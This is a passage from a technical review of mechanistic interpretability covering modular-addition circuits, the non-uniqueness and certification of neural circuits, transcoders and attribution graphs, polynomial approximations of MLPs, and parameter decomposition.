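Expanding the square gives the product 2 cos α · cos β, which equals cos(α + β) + cos(α − β). The output weight for answer c is cos(kc + φ_a + φ_b). Multiplying this by cos(α + β) gives the term ½cos(k(a + b − c)). The phases cancel in this term, so it adds up across neurons. Every other term still contains a random phase and averages out in a wide network. If both inputs have the same phase φ, the output phase is 2φ, as in Yip's ReLU network.

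Gromov trained such networks and found that their phases approximately satisfied this condition. Yip and colleagues object that he didn't show that trained networks follow the formula. His evidence was somewhat stronger than they suggest, because they mention only that his weights had a single frequency and leave out the phases. But he didn't bound the error for a trained network.

He also reported that the same weights work with ReLU if the layer is wider, but had no proof of this. The reason it is harder to prove is clear from what each function does to a cosine:

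cos²θ = 1/2 + (1/2) cos 2θ

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2) cos θ + (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − (2/(15π)) cos 4θ + …

The square and the ReLU both contain the cos 2θ that the network needs. The square adds only a constant, and three neurons with evenly spaced phases are enough to cancel it and give the integral exactly. The ReLU adds infinitely many other terms, which a finite number of neurons cancels only approximately. Yip and colleagues therefore had to bound the error, which was the hard part. A bilinear layer also produces the needed products directly, as a later section explains.

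In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the extra terms are unimportant to the trained solution. They trained a 512-neuron ReLU network with p = 23 and then replaced its activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers. The formulas predict this drop because neither cos θ nor cos³θ contains a cos 2θ term.

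For the squared version, He and colleagues derived an exact formula for the logits, assuming that every frequency has the same number of neurons and that their phases are balanced. Apart from a constant, the formula raises the logits of only three answers, the correct answer a + b and the incorrect answers 2a and 2b, which are raised half as much. For 3 + 5, the logit for 8 is therefore higher than those for 6 and 10.

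### How training finds the solution

The formulas explain the trained weights but not why training produces them. He and colleagues studied this mainly for squared activations and very small initial weights. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and early in training each frequency grows independently. If α and β are now the sizes of one frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, α grows at a rate of about

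2p · α · β · cos(2φ − ψ)

Growth is fastest when ψ = 2φ, and training also rotates the phases towards this relation. Larger components grow faster, so a frequency that starts slightly larger and better aligned eventually dominates the neuron. For a ReLU neuron that already has a single frequency, they calculated that training also pushes it towards multiples of that frequency, but this push weakens roughly as the square of the multiple.

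This analysis starts by splitting the weights into frequencies, so it assumes that frequencies are the right things to study. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derived the frequencies from the training data. For a fixed a, the addition table matches each b with an answer shifted by a. Fourier waves are the patterns that every such shift only multiplies by a constant, so each frequency evolves separately. Wang and colleagues also found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, removes neurons whose frequencies grow too slowly. Their proof requires an activation function that is smooth near zero, such as GELU, so it does not apply to ReLU.

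A periodic activation function makes the task much easier. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two sine neurons with biases can add any number of inputs modulo p. If S is the ordinary sum, one neuron can compute sin(2πS/p) and the other cos(2πS/p), which is a sine with a shifted phase. For each candidate answer c, the output weights can combine these into cos(2π(S − c)/p), which is largest when c is correct.

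Huang and Li proved that a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m numbers modulo p. With p = 59, adding a thousand numbers takes at least 16 neurons, but for two numbers the bound is negative, so it doesn't restrict the network's size. They also proved that the same network can't be exactly right for two values of m unless those values differ by a multiple of p. This supports the view that the complicated part of Yip's explanation comes from the ReLU rather than from addition.

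### The work involved, and why it succeeded

Explaining this one-layer network took several research groups. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis needed "significant amounts of manual effort", and it left the MLP unexplained. Yip and colleagues call their approach "highly labour intensive" and say it needs automated tools before it is practically useful. Training one of their networks took about 12 minutes on a single graphics card, so computing power was not the obstacle.

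Their method relied on unusual features of the network. They could sort the neurons by a single number, the phase, and the neurons' outputs changed smoothly with phase. This let them replace a sum over neurons with an integral they could solve. They believe some of the steps could help with other MLPs, even without an exact formula. But the 200 neurons in Llama's agreement circuit have no known ordering of this kind.

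Researchers also knew from the mathematics of the task which patterns to look for. *A Toy Model of Universality*, a 2023 study of how networks learn group operations, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition. Even modular multiplication looked much harder at first. Gromov trained networks to do it but couldn't find a formula for the weights, and later work found that the solutions seemed to need every frequency.

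*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this complexity came from using the wrong kind of Fourier transform. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so we can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶ = 1. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent, the embedding again used only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network had turned multiplication into addition, but researchers had to know to look at the exponents to see this.

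## Whether a recovered circuit is unique and provably right

Yip and colleagues could derive their account of modular addition from the weights. For most circuits, the evidence is weaker, showing only that a subgraph reproduces a behaviour in some test. Different subgraphs may pass the same test, and a subgraph that passes on a sample of inputs may fail on others.

### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

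Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the first problem by training MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and keeping the networks small enough to list every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with its behaviour, giving about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

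These counts come from a circuit-first strategy, which finds a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. ACDC and attribution methods carry out the first half of it. A network with only two hidden neurons shows how the second half can go wrong:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),  y = h1 + h2

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
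| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here h1 means "x1 and not x2", and h2 means "x2 and not x1". The last step could be either OR or XOR, because these gates differ only when both inputs are 1, and h1 and h2 are never both 1. In a larger circuit, several gates can be ambiguous like this, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

The algorithm-first strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate variables. It tests each match with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching:

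1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the base, but give the chosen neurons their values from the source.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the matching variable its value from the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. In the example, suppose that h2 carries the variable "x2 and not x1", and count any output above 0.5 as 1. There are 16 base-source pairs. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 1), the intervention makes both neurons equal 1 and the network outputs 2, which counts as 1. The algorithm that ends in OR also gives 1, but the one that ends in XOR gives 0. Both algorithms agree with the network on the other 15 pairs, so OR has an accuracy of 1 and XOR has 15/16, or about 0.94. The intervention distinguishes two explanations that normal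 activations can't, but it does so by putting the network in a state that it never reaches by itself.

Even a perfect score doesn't identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it in the network. The algorithm "work out whether the inputs differ, then report the answer" also scores 1 if h1 and h2 together carry its single variable. If another layer copied y into a new neuron, that neuron could carry the variable equally well. These descriptions are compatible because they describe the same computation in different detail or at different stages. But Méloux and colleagues also found networks that matched several different algorithms.

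Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. But different levels of abstraction can't explain most of the 535.8 interpretations per XOR circuit, because these all describe the circuit in terms of logic gates.

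The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size, which is discouraging for work on language models. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron group that a typical study would report. In pretrained models from three families, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

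### Prediction, control and stricter tests

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations don't need to be unique, as long as they predict what the network does and help people control it. For the two-neuron network, OR and XOR predict the output equally well on all four inputs. But someone who plans to switch on both neurons needs to know which is right. The reply is therefore convincing only if the tests include the interventions people intend to make.

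Others would keep uniqueness as a goal and tighten the criteria for choosing a circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit can still leave a tie, as it does for an OR network like the one in the section on activation patching. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a version in which two nodes, A and B, both copy the input X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful, so requiring the smallest rules out {A, B} but does not decide between {A} and {B}.

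Single-node interventions distinguish the three circuits. If X = 1 and we set A to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit {A} outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out {B} in the same way. Only {A, B} responds like the full model to every such intervention. The stricter test therefore selects the largest circuit, which the preference for small circuits had eliminated.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

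Even if many circuits pass a test, they may all be partial views of the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and must then predict the target. The researchers drew words from a different frequency band in each of four conditions, and sampled words by their natural frequency in a control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), with fresh word sequences each time, which gave 75 circuits.

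The circuits had quite different edges. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%, so word frequency affected the edges much less than repeating the search did. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for a band. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on the data from another search as on the data from their own, with ratios of 0.990 to 1.017.

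Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the universal core, the edges that appeared in every condition, and added the edges found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other conditions, so the supposedly specialised edges helped nearly as much with words from other bands. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy the circuits gained over the universal core.

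Interchange interventions gave the same result. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another sequence, then checked whether the model predicted the other sequence's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two sequences came from the same band.

To check that these tests do not always find circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on the first token, a model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the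 other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the mechanisms are this distinct.

This is good evidence that circuits with different edges can implement the same algorithm. The circuits were also not independent backups for one another, because removing any one of them reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement had similar results, with band-specific edges 94% to 99% as helpful on other bands as on their own.

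But the nodes were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so two circuits could share an MLP while using different neurons inside it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of these larger nodes contain mostly the same MLP blocks, even for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied from one input to another. We don't know whether these neuron circuits also share one mechanism.

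*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices in the analysis rather than word frequency, and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The safest approach is to repeat the search, test each circuit on the other searches' data, and trust mainly the edges that keep appearing. The 75 circuits also provide no evidence about the other half of the XOR problem, in which a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations.

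### Why the best circuit is hard to find

The smallest faithful circuit is hard to find, even with a better algorithm, because there are so many candidates. A network with 31 neurons has about 2.1 billion subsets of neurons, and each additional neuron doubles that number. For the 458,752 hidden neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the number of subsets has about 138,000 digits.

A problem with many candidate answers can still be easy if some method avoids checking them all, as with finding the shortest route on a map. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many questions about circuits in MLPs, no such method is likely to exist. Some of their proofs take a puzzle already considered hard, such as finding k people in a social network who all know one another, and turn it into an MLP, so that a fast method for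 finding circuits would also solve the puzzle quickly. Decades of work have produced no fast method for such puzzles, so there is probably none for circuits either.

Many of these problems stay hard even if one accepts an approximate answer. Requiring the circuit to work on every input adds another difficulty, because checking even one candidate may require considering all the inputs. But these are worst-case results, so they don't show that every trained network is hard to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also found less ambitious questions that are easy to answer.

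Accepting a weaker kind of minimality makes the problem easier. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan illustrate four kinds with a network that combines six nodes by XOR. The nodes are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, and v6 = 0. Equal nodes cancel, so the output is x2.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the nodes breaks it | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
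| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v1 |

Sixteen of the 64 possible subsets compute x2 correctly. Five of these are subset-minimal, and only {v1} has the smallest possible size. Removing one node at a time can miss a smaller correct circuit. Removing any single node from {v1, v2, v3} breaks the circuit, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which is correct.

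Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in very few tests. It puts the nodes in order and tries removing the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more nodes, and otherwise fewer, halving the range of possible cutoffs each time. For 458,752 neurons this takes about 19 tests, while a single greedy pass takes one test per neuron. But the search guarantees only that at least one neuron in the circuit is essential, so the circuit may contain many that aren't.

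### Certifying a circuit over a region

The second problem is that researchers test faithfulness on a finite set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous region of inputs.

Their simplest guarantee concerns small changes to the input. For an MNIST classifier, which recognises handwritten digits, they took three images of the same digit and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01. The requirement was

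|logit of the full network − logit of the circuit| ≤ 2

for the correct digit and for every image in the region. Neurons outside the circuit were set to zero.

To check this, they combine the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier looks for an input in the region that makes the two logits differ by more than 2. It can't try every image, so it calculates limits on each neuron's value. For example, if a ReLU neuron's pre-activation lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2. When the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into one case with a neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, which tightens the limits. If the difference can't exceed 2 in any case, this proves the guarantee.

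The search is greedy, like ACDC, but it removes neurons instead of edges and uses this proof as its test. Hadad and colleagues compared this search with a version that used only the three images themselves. The classifier had hidden layers of 13 and 11 ReLU neurons, and they counted 31 neurons as candidates for the circuit.

| MNIST, averages over 100 circuits | Tested on the images only | Certified |
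|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the circuit | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Circuits that hold over the whole region | 19.2% | 100% |
| Time per circuit | 0.3 seconds | 612 seconds |

Only about a fifth of the ordinary circuits survived tiny changes to the images. The search removes neurons until the difference is just under the limit of 2, so a slight change to an image can push the difference over the limit. About three more neurons were enough to get the guarantee.

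The guarantee becomes less useful as the region grows. When each pixel could change by up to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits held over the whole region. The certified circuits had 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, and each took 1,700 seconds. Circuits that include nearly the whole network explain very little, even when they are certified.

A second guarantee covers the choice of ablation. Earlier sections showed that zero, mean and resample ablation can rank circuits differently. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to stay faithful when the neurons outside it are set to the values they would have for any input in the region. They check this by adding another copy of the network, with its own input, to supply those values. On MNIST, only 58.0% of circuits found with zero ablation and 55.7% of those found with mean ablation met this standard. All the certified circuits met it, and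 they were slightly smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation.

This guarantee can also remove some of the ambiguity in the A OR B example. If B may take either of its normal values, then the circuit {A} fails when X = 0 and B = 1, because the output becomes 1. The circuit {B} fails in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}.

Combining the two guarantees can also make a greedy search more reliable. Adding a node can break a circuit. In the six-node XOR network, for example, {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2} is not. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the circuit meets both guarantees, the region for patched values includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs counts as possible. One greedy pass then always finds a subset-minimal circuit. The condition on mixtures is strict, since the real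 network may never produce them.

Under the same conditions, they can calculate a lower limit on circuit size. If removing a group of neurons from the full network breaks the guarantee, every valid circuit must contain at least one neuron from that group. The smallest set that includes a neuron from every such group is therefore no larger than the smallest valid circuit. In some MNIST runs, the greedy circuit was exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit was valid.

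The networks are still tiny. The MNIST classifier has 10,479 parameters. The image classifier with the most components in the study had 72 convolutional filters, and the search, which treated each filter as a single unit, took about 50 minutes per circuit. At the MNIST rate of about 20 seconds per neuron, searching Llama's hidden neurons would take over 100 days, and each check would be vastly harder because verification is a hard problem in the worst case.

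The certificates also cover only small regions around a few inputs, so they don't establish a circuit for recognising a digit in general. Choosing other images may give a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this instability with guarantees of robustness to changes in the set of examples. A certificate doesn't explain what the circuit computes, either. The compact proofs for modular addition were more informative here because they relied on an explanation of the neurons.

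### Starting from the Boolean circuit

Another option is to build the network from a known circuit. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn a Boolean formula from examples and then convert it into a ReLU network. Their algorithm, MACCHIATO, builds the formula in stages:

1. Estimate how often flipping each input bit changes the answer, and select a few of the most influential bits.
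2. Make a small table of the most common answer for each combination of those bits, leaving ties and missing combinations blank.
3. Use Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, to find a short formula that fits the table.
4. Find the examples that the formula gets wrong, and repeat the process to predict these errors. Combining the new formula with the old one by XOR corrects them.

Suppose the target is x3 XOR (x1 AND x2), all eight inputs are available, and each stage may use two bits. Flipping x3 always changes the answer, while flipping x1 or x2 changes it half the time. The first stage selects x3, then breaks the tie between x1 and x2 by selecting x1. When x1 = 0, the answer equals x3. When x1 = 1, the answers are evenly split for each value of x3, so x3 is the simplest of the best-fitting formulas. It is wrong exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1. The second stage therefore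 finds x1 AND x2, and the XOR of the two formulas is the target.

The conversion replaces each gate with a small group of ReLU neurons, such as the AND neuron from earlier (ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)) or the two-neuron XOR network from the start of this section. Ghoukasian and Kratsios proved that the finished network computes exactly the same function as the formula on all Boolean inputs. The certificate applies to these groups and their connections, so individual neurons need not have a meaning of their own.

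This doesn't prove that the formula is the true rule behind the examples. A separate theorem bounds the expected error, but it assumes that the algorithm identifies the influential bits correctly and that each stage's errors depend on only a few bits. In experiments on synthetic tasks, the networks outperformed conventionally trained MLPs of the same depth and width in several settings with little data, and did worse in others. Further training can invalidate the certificate because it changes the weights that implement the gates.

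The certificate also doesn't make the explanation unique. Someone who received only the weights of a converted XOR gate could still interpret its final addition as OR. The designers know which formula they used, but nobody knows this about a network trained in the usual way.

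## Rewriting a trained MLP: transcoders, polynomial fits and weight decomposition

A network trained in the usual way comes with no formula to check an explanation against, but researchers can still look for a description of its MLPs that is easier to understand, without changing the network. They can train a wide, sparse network to imitate each MLP, fit a polynomial to its outputs, or split its weight matrices into simpler parts. The neuron-level circuits described earlier use the network's own units instead, but they often contain hundreds of neurons with unclear meanings.

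### Transcoders

Suppose a learned feature before an MLP is active on Polish surnames, and patching it changes another feature after the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always have it. The gradient between the two features doesn't show this either, because it passes through all the MLP's neurons and so changes with the input.

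A transcoder avoids this problem by bypassing the neurons. It is a wide network that learns to imitate the MLP while keeping few of its own units active:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)

The first term measures how badly the transcoder imitates the MLP, and the second penalises feature activity. A larger λ makes the features sparser but the imitation worse. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but it learns to reproduce its own input instead of the MLP's output.

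Every feature has an encoder vector e (its row of W_enc) and a decoder vector d (its column of W_dec). Feature i adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, and a feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with e_j. Leaving aside layer normalisation, feature i therefore directly contributes

z_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)

to the pre-activation of feature j. Only z_i depends on the input. If d_i · e_j is 0.5, then feature i contributes 2 on a prompt where its activation is 4 and nothing where it is inactive. The fixed product describes the connection for all prompts at once, which is what the gradient through the original MLP couldn't do. When attention carries the signal to another token, the contribution also depends on the attention weights, which vary by prompt.

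The same method works with token embeddings in place of decoder vectors. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues could infer this without running the model on any text.

They trained transcoders on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders at combining sparsity with accuracy. They inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

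### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often reappears in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path made of seven Copenhagen features in a row. They preferred a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its reconstruction of the MLP output in layer l is

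ŷ(l) = W(1→l) z(1) + W(2→l) z(2) + … + W(l→l) z(l)

where z(k) holds the activations of the features that read from layer k. This reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because they used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

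To get closer to the original model, they studied one prompt at a time and froze the attention weights and layer normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. They also added an error term at every layer and position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the reconstruction. The corrected model therefore gives exactly the original output on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

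An attribution graph shows how the corrected model reaches its output. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. Each edge is the source's activation times a weight that is fixed for the prompt, and the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, typically removing 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

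Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest started at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, the figure for the same prompt was 37%. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information between token positions. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acted mainly by changing where the model attends.

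Their graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more complete. One path works out the last digit, while others estimate the size of the sum. The last-digit path includes a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This intermediate step helps because a single ReLU feature that adds one contribution from each number can't be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but inactive for all sums other than 5. If it is active for both, their pre-activations are positive. The pre-activations for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be positive, which makes the feature active for a sum of 4 or 6.

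The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of features in the original model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same logic it should have given 92.

Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. One layer after a disturbance, the corrected model also responded much as the original did, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short chains in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, several groups have since built attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

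### When the imitation uses a different method

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs without computing them the way the MLP does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note, gives an example with a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. Olah trained a transcoder on mostly random data, but about 5% of the examples were the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

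The original network treats p like any other input, and a faithful transcoder needs three active features to reproduce its output. Olah's transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on p and produced all three 1s at once. This feature could be, for example, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), which gives the right output on p. But if x1 rises to 1.1, all three outputs rise, whereas in the original network only the first does. The sparsity penalty encourages this memorisation because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. Training the transcoder to match the network's derivatives as well as its outputs mostly solved the problem in this example.

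Cross-layer transcoders have an additional problem, because they can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

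i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and the same holds for the other pair. The output i is therefore 1 only when the two values in each pair differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Four such features, one for each input where i is 1, are enough to compute i in a single step.

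Blocking e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer makes the real network always output 0. The transcoder's circuit wrongly predicts no change, because it computes i directly from a, b, c and d. Per-layer transcoders found both steps.

The training objective favours the shortcut of using one early feature in place of two. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the sparsity penalty depends on a feature's activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 2. The penalty also levels off as this length grows, which increases the advantage of using a single feature.

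It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows the true circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder gave very different accounts of how the model predicts "sell" in the text of the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph led almost directly from the first layers to the answer, suggesting that the model had memorised the text. Ameisen and colleagues had warned of the same risk in their Copenhagen example, where the cross-layer graph hid a series of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. An intermediate step's absence from a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skips it, though a step that appears in the graph and passes an intervention test is much better supported.

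### Polynomial fits

Transcoders can pick up patterns in the data that the network doesn't use. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) try to reduce this problem by using only the inputs' mean and covariance. They assume the inputs are Gaussian and calculate the linear or quadratic function that approximates the MLP with the smallest mean squared error.

For a linear function βᵀx + α, this is ordinary least squares:

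β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]  and  α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x]

Normally one would estimate these quantities from samples. For Gaussian inputs, a result called Stein's lemma gives them directly from the weights:

Cov[σ(h), x_j] = Cov[h, x_j] · E[σ′(h)]

Here h is a neuron's pre-activation and σ′ is the slope of its activation function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the neuron is active. Working through the algebra gives

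βᵀ = W_out P W_in

where P is a diagonal matrix of these probabilities. This is the effective matrix W_out D(x) W_in from earlier, with averages in place of the ones and zeros in D(x).

For the quadratic fit, Belrose and Rigg treat every product x_i x_j as an extra input and solve the same kind of problem. The table shows both fits for one ReLU neuron whose pre-activation h follows a standard normal distribution. The linear fit is 0.40 + 0.50h, and the quadratic fit is 0.20 + 0.50h + 0.20h².

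| Pre-activation h | ReLU(h) | Linear fit | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.90 | 3.49 |

The linear fit explains 73% of the variance in this neuron's output and the quadratic fit explains 97%. The quadratic fit is still wrong at the extremes, and it has no threshold below which the output stays at zero.

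Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise MNIST digits. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They measured this on artificial images drawn from a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten digits. MNIST suits the method unusually well, since people have difficulty telling such images from real ones.

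The quadratic fit also came only partly from a formula. An image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 products of pixels, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg first calculated the coefficients for independent standard normal inputs, which make this matrix diagonal, and then adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent on the artificial images.

The fits do capture directions that the network relies on. Belrose and Rigg removed the linear fit's most important directions from the test images. Removing four cut the network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits.

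The unexplained 5% could still contain important behaviour, because rare events contribute little to variance. Suppose an output normally has a variance of 1, but the network adds 10 to it on one input in 10,000. This adds only about 0.01 to the variance, so a fit could explain 99% of the total and miss the behaviour.

Neurons that are rarely active are also harder to fit. If a neuron computes ReLU(h − 2) for a standard normal h, it is active on 2.3% of inputs, and the best quadratic explains 35% of its variance. Networks in superposition use this kind of negative bias to remove interference, so a quadratic may fail where the threshold matters most. Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. A bilinear layer, which the next section covers, is exactly quadratic, so a quadratic fits it without error.

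### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's weights and nonlinearities and writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W = p_1 q_1ᵀ + p_2 q_2ᵀ + … + p_C q_Cᵀ

Component c takes the dot product of the input with q_c and multiplies p_c by the result, so it contributes nothing when the input is orthogonal to q_c. W has infinitely many such decompositions, so the aim is to find one in which only a few components matter on any given input. There can be more components than W has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

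Braun and colleagues introduced the original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in the same 2025 work as the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. On each input, the method used gradients to select the k most important components and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and that nobody knows the right k for a realistic network in advance.

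Their stochastic version uses the smaller components shown above and doesn't need k. For each component, a small network predicts its importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1. A component with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The training objective asks for three things at once:

- The components add up to the original weights.
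- The output stays the same under the random multipliers.
- The importances are as small as possible.

The random multipliers make this test stricter than an ordinary ablation. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so an ordinary ablation could make both seem unimportant. Random multipliers usually shrink the two by different amounts, which changes the output and shows that both matter. Faithfulness scores for a circuit of neurons can miss this kind of cancellation.

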